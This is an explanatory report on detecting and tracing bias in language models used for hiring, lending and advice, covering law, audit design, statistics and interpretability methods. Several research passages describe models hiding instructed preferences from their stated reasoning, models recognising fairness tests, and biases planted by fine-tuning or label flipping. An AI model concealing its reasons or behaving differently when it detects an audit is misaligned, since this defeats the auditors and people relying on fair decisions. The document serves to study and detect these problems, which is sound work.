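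Pooling data from many jobs gives a larger sample but can hide disparities in individual jobs. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, screened between 2018 and 2022 by pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which meets the guideline. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the guideline for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

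These were not language models, and the games contained no names or other explicit signs of race. The researchers also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not say how much of the difference was unjustified.

### When many employers use the same model

An applicant rejected by a biased recruiter can apply elsewhere, but that may not help if every employer uses the same model. This is an example of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the common worry that a shared algorithm could lock some people out of a whole market for jobs or loans.

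The pymetrics data contain some evidence of this. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, and among those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The observed figures were also significantly above a more careful baseline that Bommasani and colleagues based on each position's own rejection rate.

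For comparison, they analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers would tend to reject some of the same people even without sharing an algorithm.

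Applicants rejected by an employer using one language model may fare no better with an employer using another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants independently. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but the models also shared mistakes on general knowledge questions, and more accurate models shared more of them.

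The format of the decision matters too. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between two candidates, their errors agreed more than 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the models could decline to choose, their errors agreed less often than chance.

Shared training data may be one reason for such overlap. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike for individuals and groups, while the effect of sharing a model depended on how developers adapted it. A bias in a widely used preference dataset, such as the Helpful and Harmless data, could likewise reach many employers who believe they are using different products.

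Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that these worries are overstated. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. An applicant rejected by one employer can still be hired by another using the same algorithm, because once the first has hired the top candidate, the next can hire the runner-up. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each employer filled one job, and found some benefits of a shared model. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better. Applying to 30 employers instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances under the shared model but increased them sevenfold when employers ranked people at random, so the shared model put people with little time to apply at less of a disadvantage.

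The argument about the number of jobs doesn't cover who gets them. Hedden and Raghavan show that if algorithms rank people at random, a group is equally likely to lose out whether employers share one algorithm or use several. But an imported bias is systematic. If half of all employers' models favour a group and half disfavour it, the effects partly cancel over a long job search, which doesn't happen with a single shared bias. Replacing one model with several still achieves little if they all lean the same way, as the models from several companies did in Karvonen and Marks' hiring tests.

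Human recruiters are biased too. In the experiment with fictitious applicants, the economists found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. A slightly biased model could therefore be an improvement on some of the recruiters it replaces, and a fair assessment would test both on the same applications. Hedden and Raghavan add that one shared algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and remove. An auditor can give a model the same résumé under thousands of names, which would be impractical with a recruiter. This helps only if somebody with access to the model runs the test, and until then the model repeats the same bias in every decision.

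### Differences that are warranted

Some differences in treatment are correct. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a synagogue that may legally consider only Reform Jews when hiring an executive director. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

They then wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Two scores summarise the results:

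difference awareness = correct distinctions / all questions that call for one
contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was warranted)

A model that treats everyone identically scores zero on difference awareness, while one that always distinguishes between groups can score well on difference awareness but not on contextual awareness. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these new measures. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

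Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then deny it. A developer who responds to an imported bias by demanding identical answers about every group could therefore introduce factual errors.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked models to first decide whether group membership should matter, then answer. Across ten models and four of Wang and colleagues' datasets, this method produced higher difference awareness than four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 model-dataset combinations. A model could also raise that score by distinguishing between groups more often in general, so the gain is useful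 only if contextual awareness does not fall.

The right answer to some of these questions depends on your values. One dataset asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, and counts "yes" as correct because they are underrepresented. An opponent of affirmative action would disagree. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the datasets that suit their purpose and values.

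Treating groups differently requires a justification, and an imported bias has none because nobody chose it for a reason. It could still match a warranted difference by luck, so a developer who finds such a bias should ask whether the group ought to matter in that task before removing it.

### The law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating people worse in employment because of their race, sex, religion or national origin. It also prohibits some practices with a disparate impact, which look neutral but disadvantage a group, whatever the employer intended. An employer who doesn't know that a model is biased has no discriminatory motive, so disparate impact is usually the more natural claim.

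The applicant must show that the practice caused the disparity, but not how the model acquired its bias. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the applicant can counter that a less discriminatory alternative was available. Failing the four-fifths guideline may lead to an investigation but does not by itself make a practice illegal.

The federal government is withdrawing its support for this approach. A 2025 executive order called disparate-impact liability into question. In June 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded that the framework in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures is inconsistent with Title VII. The four-fifths guideline comes from this 1978 document. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its part of the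 guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. No final rule appears to have come out by early December. Rescission would not repeal disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and private applicants can still sue.

The best-known test of these rules for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California against a company that sells hiring software. According to the law firm DWT (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools rely on biased training data or reproduce past discrimination. In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 or over join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard for this step is low. The plaintiffs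 also want the court to certify nationwide classes for claims about race, sex, age and disability.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse those classes and break up the age collective. Workday argues that employers, not Workday, made the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

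The Workday case doesn't depend on preference training, but it illustrates how hard an automated decision can be to contest. To belong to the collective, applicants must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, which a rejected applicant would rarely know.

### The law in the European Union

EU directives prohibit discrimination in employment by race, sex, age, religion, disability and sexual orientation, and some also cover access to goods and services. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of such a characteristic, and it does not require intent. An applicant could therefore argue that she faced direct discrimination if a model ranked her lower because her name suggested her ethnicity. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact, and an employer can justify it by showing that the practice is an appropriate and necessary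 means to a legitimate aim. EU law has no fixed threshold like the four-fifths guideline.

The rules on evidence may help claimants when a bias is unexplained. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer whose pay system lacked all transparency had to prove it fair once a worker showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees. By analogy, an employer who could not explain a model's rankings might struggle to rebut statistics showing a gap. The claimant would still need those statistics, which are hard for one rejected applicant to collect.

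The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems for recruitment and for assessing people's credit as high-risk, and requires their providers to examine training data, presumably including preference pairs, for possible biases. Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such systems until December 2027 at the latest, so they may not yet apply.

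## Detecting a bias from a deployed model's outputs

People outside the company that made a model can test it for bias by sending it prompts and comparing the answers. Their main tool is the counterfactual pair, two prompts that are identical except for one detail, such as an applicant's name. If the answers differ consistently across many pairs, that detail caused the difference.

### Choosing what to change

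A tester can signal race with a name, an explicit statement or a dialect. Testers often use names because real applications contain them, but names suggest more than race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) showed four models 30 names with no other information. All four identified the intended race every time, but two also rated the Black-coded names as the least familiar. *AgentFairBench* warns that race, social status and familiarity are correlated in such names.

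The age and popularity of names can also complicate tests for racial bias. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a gap in a sentence with one of two first names. The models preferred white names to others, but a name's age and popularity mattered more than race. If the Black names in a test are newer or rarer than the white ones, the apparent racial bias may partly be a response to age or popularity. The length of a name in tokens can differ by group too. Of the 60 names that *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) used to test search models, those that split into several tokens were mostly Asian, Black and Hispanic.

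Testers can reduce these problems by using many names per group, matching the names across groups on age, popularity and perceived class, and checking that no single name accounts for the result. A statement such as "I am a Black man" avoids some of the ambiguity, but few real applicants write one.

The way a test signals a user's race can also reverse its result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit labels, and measured how each signal changed the answers. These changes correlated at about 0.98 between Black and white users when the type of signal was the same, but at only about 0.66 between different types of signal for the same race.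 In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals produced more favourable answers for Black users and others produced less favourable ones. A test that uses only names therefore doesn't establish how a model treats Black people in general.

### Keeping everything else the same

Even a careful study can mistake a flaw in its design for a bias in the model. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to judge job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. In each of these areas, their main test put each of 40 names on each of 12 profiles. In a smaller test with reworded instructions, résumés with Black names seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower. But that test's schedule had assigned Black names to weaker résumés more often. When the researchers compared names on the same résumés, the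 gap shrank to 0.01.

When the models ranked four applications, being listed first also improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. That was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the data could not establish which effect was really larger. Testers should therefore put every group in each place in the list equally often.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different decisions, and a difference between one pair of outputs is weak evidence of bias. Repeating each prompt reduces this noise, but even a thousand runs of one résumé show only how the model treats that résumé. A general claim requires testing many different résumés.

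### How many answers a test needs

Suppose that a model accepts a share p of applicants and a tester wants to detect a gap of d between two groups. If the groups' applications are unrelated, the number needed from each group is:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With p near 50%, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,570 outputs per group, and a 1-point gap takes about 39,200.

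Pairing can reduce these numbers. If the tester submits each application under both names, only the pairs that receive different decisions contain evidence of a gap. McNemar's test checks whether significantly more of those pairs favour one name than the other. The number of pairs needed is roughly:

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s / d²

Here s is the share of pairs with different decisions.

| Share of pairs with different decisions | Pairs for a 5-point gap | Pairs for a 1-point gap | Pairs for a 5-point gap, corrected for 100 tests |
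|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,570 | 39,200 | 3,740 |
| 20% | 630 | 15,700 | 1,490 |
| 10% | 310 | 7,800 | 750 |

Pairing helps when the model usually makes the same decision under both names. If the two decisions match only 50% of the time, they are no more alike than two coin tosses, and pairing has no benefit.

The last column adjusts for testing many details at once. A tester who checks 100 irrelevant details at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents most of these by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Here that lowers the level to 0.05% and requires about 2.4 times as many pairs. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

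After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, none of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons remained significant. To check that their ranking test could find a bias, they added artificial gaps to the data. The test estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

Vohra and Ravikiran estimated that, in interview decisions, the models accepted Black candidates 0.2 percentage points less often than white ones, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. Karvonen and Marks found a clear bias in favour of Black candidates, but only after adding realistic details about the employer to the prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran used very short prompts, so both results could be right.

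### Finding biases nobody thought to test

Counterfactual pairs reveal a bias only if someone thinks to vary the right detail. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for which details to vary in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). The seven models they tested were Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students, with 1,336 to 2,500 applications per task.

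For each task, OpenAI's o3 model reads 30 varied applications, but not the tested model's decisions, and proposes details that might sway a biased person, such as gender, tone or knowledge of a language. It also writes instructions for making each detail more or less prominent, and GPT-4.1 mini follows them to produce two versions of each application.

Another model checks a sample of these pairs for unintended changes. The researchers discard a detail if fewer than three-quarters of its pairs pass this check, which eliminated 235 of 556 candidates. For example, pairs meant to differ only in a university's prestige often differed in degree level too.

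The tested model then decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning. The researchers report a bias if the decisions significantly favour one version, under McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction, and the model cites the detail as a reason no more than 30% of the time in the pairs where its decision changed. They start with 200 applications, add more in stages, and drop details that are unlikely to reach significance, which saves about a third of the cost. The whole study cost about $5,000, or $97 for each bias found.

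An analysis of model outputs found 52 biases, which changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In one pair of loan applications given to Claude Sonnet 4, the applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. The model rejected him when he was described as Caucasian, on the grounds that the income was implausible for a janitor. It approved him when he was described as African American, on the grounds that the same income was strong. Across all the pairs in which changing the applicant's ethnicity changed the decision, the model's explanations cited ethnicity only 1.7% of the time.

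Excluding Grok, which was analysed separately, all 22 gender biases favoured women. All 21 race or ethnicity biases, including one about religion, favoured the group associated with a minority. The 43 biases are not all independent findings, because some come from signalling the same attribute to the same model in different ways. For instance, four of the gender biases come from Claude Sonnet 4 in the hiring task. That task also used Karvonen and Marks' résumés, so it partly repeats their study. But the loan and admissions results agree with the hiring results, and the models come from several companies.

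Arcuschin and colleagues suggest overcorrection in safety training as a possible cause, but they tested only finished models and say they have no direct evidence for it.

The method also found biases that a standard test of race and gender would miss. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language, and QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who knew Spanish, which the job did not require. In a follow-up with four other models, Spanish had the largest effect in three of them, while French and German had little. This suggests the models responded partly to ethnicity, not just language skills, but each test used only 200 pairs and none of the effects was statistically significant after correction.

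To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The method found 34 of the 40 biases they planted this way. When they repeated the loan test on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, they found a gender bias in every run but a bias towards ethnic minorities in only two. A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased, and repeating the test will not find a bias that o3 never proposes.

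### Names in real conversations

Most people use chatbots to get help, not to screen applicants. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) studied this more common use. The researchers had six of the company's models answer 1.1 million opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations as if the user had a different first name. This resembles ordinary use because ChatGPT can remember a user's name.

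GPT-4o then compared the answers without seeing the names and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The researchers subtracted the share of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the share that followed one, so that chance differences would cancel out. Their example is a request for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a model picks each meaning half the time for everyone, the woman will get education and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another quarter, so the net rate is zero.

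The newer models had a net rate for gender below 0.1% on random conversations. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it was over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for the other models.

The researchers also looked for differences they had not foreseen. GPT-4o read small batches of answers, proposed features that might distinguish the two groups, and then labelled a much larger set of answers for each feature. It judged GPT-4o mini's language simpler for the user with a female name in 52.1% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. People might not notice this difference, because GPT-4o's simplicity ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.48. The correlation was 0.86 for gender stereotypes and 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users.

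Because OpenAI had earlier checkpoints, Eloundou and colleagues could also compare four models before and after reinforcement learning. On 19 selected tasks, harmful gender stereotypes were about a fifth as common afterwards. This is evidence that preference training does not always make bias worse, although other safeguards added after supervised fine-tuning may have contributed. The comparison measured stereotypes in answers to users, which could decrease while a model's hiring decisions become more biased.

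Outsiders can repeat the name test because OpenAI published the system message that gives the model a user's profile. But the test can't detect bias caused by differences in how groups write, since it changes only the name and keeps the user's message the same.

### Comparing versions of a model

Counting words is an easy way to notice that a new version of a model uses a word more often than the last one, as OpenAI did with "goblin." An outsider should send the same prompts to each version, because otherwise a change in what people ask could explain the difference. Counting the answers that contain a word is also safer than counting every occurrence, since a single story might use "goblin" twenty times.

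Detecting a change in how often a model uses a rare word takes a large sample. By the formula for independent samples, detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% of answers takes about 23,500 answers from each version. Searching a 20,000-word vocabulary for any such increase, with a Bonferroni correction, takes about 92,000 from each. To look for a bias about people, the tester can compare word counts in answers to men and women and check whether the gap changes between versions.

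A model's decisions need the same monitoring. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini asked models from five providers whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. All the models gave more money to founders from elite universities. One model was still available under its original name a year later, and its preference was about four-fifths as strong as before. The other three from the first round were no longer available through the original route, and their successors showed the preference to different degrees.

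A test result can go out of date when the provider changes the model, even if the company using it changes nothing. New York City accepts the results of a hiring tool's bias audit for up to a year, but providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes. Outsiders who want to compare versions should save the model's full answers, because they may not be able to query the old version again.

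### Multiple-choice tests and tests that models recognise

Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, but their results may not carry over to written answers. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B was the most biased of three models when it chose from fixed options and the least biased when it answered freely. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) also found that multiple-choice questions and story writing gave inconsistent results. Fixed options can't capture a condescending tone or worse advice. This is how Demir and colleagues' model could become more biased in its written answers without scoring worse on a multiple-choice test.

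Open-ended tests need a judge, and its ratings may be biased or differ from people's. The tests can also miss the topics where bias is most likely. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) points out that a fixed list of questions offers no systematic way to find those topics.

A model may also answer differently if it recognises a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the result doesn't prove that they were hiding a racial preference. But such a test can't reveal a preference even if one exists.

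The researchers disguised the test by using applications of different quality and rotating the names among them. When the models were asked in an open-ended question what the test was for, only 2% of their answers described it as a fairness test. When the question was multiple choice, 70% of answers did, but so did 74% of answers about sets of applications with no racial contrast. Offering "a test of fairness" as an option seems to have prompted the answer.

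### Asking the model for its reasons

A model can be biased even when its explanations don't show it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations often included speculation about applicants' race. For one detail in the admissions task, minority status came up in 67.5% of Grok's ordinary answers and 6% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 also favoured minority applicants, but someone reading only the explanations might conclude that Grok was the more biased model.

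Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily make it mention its biases. In the loan task, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional model built on the same base, each had three biases that its explanations didn't mention. Both models did cite nearly all the other details that significantly affected their decisions.

A prompt can also make a model's explanation misleading. The researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to political statements as a Republican would, and not to mention this in its reasoning. It never mentioned the instruction, but it agreed with the statements 23 percentage points more often than when it was given no political identity.

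## Tracing a bias to its source with access to weights, rewards or data

An investigator who has a model's earlier checkpoints can run the same test on each to find out which stage of training introduced the bias. If they can also retrain the model, they can check whether changing the suspected data or reward removes the bias.

### Running the same test at every stage

Suppose a finished hiring assistant recommends applicants from one group ten percentage points more often than those from another (the numbers are again invented). The investigator gives the same applications to the base model, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the finished model.

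| Gap in the base model | Gap after SFT | Gap after preference training | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Preference training |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | The example answers used in SFT |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Pretraining |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | Pretraining for four points, preference training for six |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | Pretraining, if SFT hid the bias and preference training brought it back |

Checkpoints saved during preference training narrow the search further, because a gap that opens in one round suggests that something new in that round caused it. The investigator has to test whether the gap changed significantly, because a gap of 3 points that isn't significant before preference training and one of 5 points that is significant afterwards may differ only by chance.

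In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used this design to study opinions. They trained Llama and Qwen base models with SFT and then preference training, saving checkpoints along the way. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came during SFT, often early on. On immigration, the share of neutral answers from a small Llama model rose by 38 points after SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chat models. After SFT on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the same base model became 15 points more supportive. The researchers suggest that WildChat made models neutral because its replies came from GPT-3.5, which tended not to take sides. If GPT-3.5 learned that habit in its own preference training,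 SFT passed it on to the models trained on WildChat.

Preference training on two public datasets changed opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, though some were large. For example, simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a method similar to DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model, raised support on climate change by 27 points.

### When the base model doesn't answer

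The first comparison is the hardest, because a base model may continue a question instead of answering it. A gap of zero could mean that the model treats everyone alike, or that its output contains few usable decisions. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question to prompt an answer. A few worked examples in the prompt can also help, but Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that early checkpoints often failed to give valid answers even after five examples.

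They therefore compared the probabilities a model gives two sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". This works at every stage of training, because any language model assigns probabilities to text. The researchers tested more than 780 checkpoints, including some from three OLMo 2 models followed from pretraining to the end of post-training. In the smallest of these models, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose mostly in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed roughly level. Post-training shifted this preference slightly, and only for some kinds of stereotype.

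Yahia and colleagues also looked for the stereotypes inside the models. They added random noise to the word for the group, which disrupts the preference for the stereotyped sentence, and then restored one internal state at a time to measure how much of the preference came back. In the post-trained model, states copied from the base model restored the preference about as well as the model's own states did. Post-training therefore seems to leave the internal basis of these stereotypes largely in place.

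These results are about associations between words, and a model's decisions and advice can change while those associations stay the same. An investigator should therefore run the sentence test on every checkpoint, and the hiring test on every checkpoint that can answer it, using the same prompt format throughout.

### Retraining with one thing changed

If the gap first appears during preference training, the cause could be the preference pairs, the reward model or the algorithm. To find out which, the investigator repeats the training from the checkpoint just before it, changing only one of the three.

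If removing the suspected pairs closes the gap, and removing the same number of other pairs doesn't, the suspected pairs contributed to the bias. If the gap remains, they may not have contributed, or other pairs may produce the same preference. If replacing the reward model removes the bias, the investigator can rebuild the original reward model on a different base model to find out whether the preference came from the pairs or from the original base model.

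Bhatia and colleagues ran a controlled version of this test. They had a Qwen model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then made two copies of the data. One copy always labelled the supportive answer as preferred, and the other always labelled the opposed answer as preferred. DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points with the first copy and moved the model part of the way towards opposition with the second. PPO changed support by no more than 2 points with either copy, probably because its KL penalty held the model close to its starting point. The same pairs can cause a large bias with one algorithm and almost none with another, so a retraining test should use the developer's own algorithm and settings.

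Chance can also change the result. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models whose training differed only in the random seed. Overall scores on one stereotype test varied by 4 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. Those seeds affected pretraining, and repeated runs of preference training may differ less. Even so, the investigator should train each version several times with different seeds before attributing a change to the data.

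### Comparing two checkpoints token by token

An investigator who can read token probabilities doesn't have to decide in advance which words to test. Juzek and Ward found overused words by comparing text from the Base and Instruct versions of Llama, but an investigator can find such changes without generating any text by comparing the two models' probabilities.

Let p be the probability that the earlier model gives a token after some prompt, and q the probability that the later model gives it. Rearranging the exact solution to the training objective gives the reward:

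r = β · (log q − log p) + constant

The constant is the same for every token that could follow the prompt, so log q − log p ranks the tokens as the reward would. Christian and colleagues use this implicit reward to compare models even when neither model derives from the other. The implicit reward is one that would turn the first model into the second, but it need not match any reward a developer used. For example, if SFT took place between two checkpoints, the implicit reward includes the effects of SFT.

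Rare tokens distort the ranking, because a tiny probability can grow ten-thousandfold and still be tiny. Christian and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

In an invented example, the prompt asks for one word to describe a job applicant with a woman's name.

| Token | p | q | log q − log p | Weighted score |
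|---|---|---|---|---|
| "warm" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.160 |
| "kind" | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| "skilled" | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.47 | −0.153 |
| A fragment of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The plain log ratio puts the code fragment far above "warm", although the later model would produce the fragment only once in a hundred million answers. The weighted score puts "warm" at the top and "skilled" at the bottom. To find out whether this shift depends on gender, the investigator repeats the calculation with a man's name. If "warm" then scores only 0.010, training changed the description of the woman much more than the description of the man.

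To validate the weighted score, Christian and colleagues planted a bias in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They fine-tuned it to reply with one of ten words related to authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy", when asked questions such as what the best thing ever is. They then searched the whole vocabulary, as they had with reward models, using question wordings kept out of the training. When the chat formatting matched the training, the weighted score ranked all ten planted words in the top ten. Three of the seven other measures also did, but the plain log ratio did not. Without that formatting, the weighted score tied for best.

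The planted bias was very strong, since the altered model answered every test question with one of the ten words. A real bias may be harder to recover, especially if it involves rare words. If training raises the probability of a slur from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the log ratio is 4.6 but the weighted score is only 0.0002. An investigator should therefore also check the plain ratio for a list of words that matter even when they are rare.

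### Explaining a reward model's scores

Once the evidence points to the reward model, the investigator needs to know which property of the answers the model rewards. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to suggest such properties. Given a prompt and two answers scored by a reward model, the explainer writes short descriptions of what may have earned the higher score, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

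The explainer first learns the format from examples that GPT-4o wrote. It then suggests several properties for each of 4,000 pairs of answers. A second language model tests each suggestion by adding the property to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both edited answers, and the suggestion passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer suggestions that passed over those that failed.

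One prompt asked why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. In the better answer, moving the direct reply to the end of the explanation lowered the score from 7.1 to 5.8.

On new pairs, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. If edits moved the scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass. A single suggestion therefore needs further testing before it can be treated as a finding.

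From 50 pairs of answers scored by a Mistral-based reward model, the researchers identified six likely biases, all about style, such as padding, polished wording and repeating details from the user's question. Their search could easily have missed a bias about people. It compares answers to the same prompt, so it can't detect whether a reward model treats two users differently. The researchers also kept only properties from pairs where the reward model disagreed with human raters, which would exclude a bias learned from those raters. To look for an imported bias, an investigator could drop that filter and supply pairs in which only one answer mentions a group.

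He and colleagues then retrained reward models with extra pairs in which the losing answer had one of the biases they had found. The Mistral-based model's accuracy on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on targeting those biases.

### Features inside the reward model

RewardExplainer needs only a reward model's scores. An investigator who also has the model's weights can examine its internal activity, which at each layer is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns to convert the list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and to rebuild the original from the nonzero entries. Each entry in the longer list, called a feature, tends to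 match one concept, which a person or a language model can name by reading the texts that activate it.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, extracted 16,384 features from a reward model trained on safety comparisons and ranked them by how much their activity differed between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o described the top feature as harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, but the feature's positive score means, under the paper's formula, that it was more active in preferred answers. The feature may also respond to refusals that mention the harm, so an investigator should read the underlying examples before trusting a feature's name.

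The researchers then used 32 safety features to find the preference pairs from which the reward model learned the most about safety. Reversing the labels on a small share of these pairs and retraining made the model much worse at judging safety but barely changed its accuracy on ordinary chat. An investigator could trace a bias similarly, by finding a feature that responds to a group's name, locating the pairs that activate it most, and retraining without them.

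Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, went further and built the autoencoder into the reward model. The score is then a weighted sum of the features' activity:

score = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + …

Here z₁ is how active the first feature is, and w₁ is the weight it was given in training. If one feature represented a group's name, its weight would show any penalty on the name. Setting that weight to zero would remove the penalty without changing the score of any answer in which the feature is inactive. This works only if the feature responds to the name and not also to abuse of the group. Developers would also have to adopt this design when they train a reward model, because it can't explain the scores of an existing one.

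### Describing what the preference data reward

Investigators can also look for a bias in the preference pairs, before any model learns from them. An early method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), turns a set of preferences into written principles that people can inspect for bias. Movva and colleagues report that their method, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

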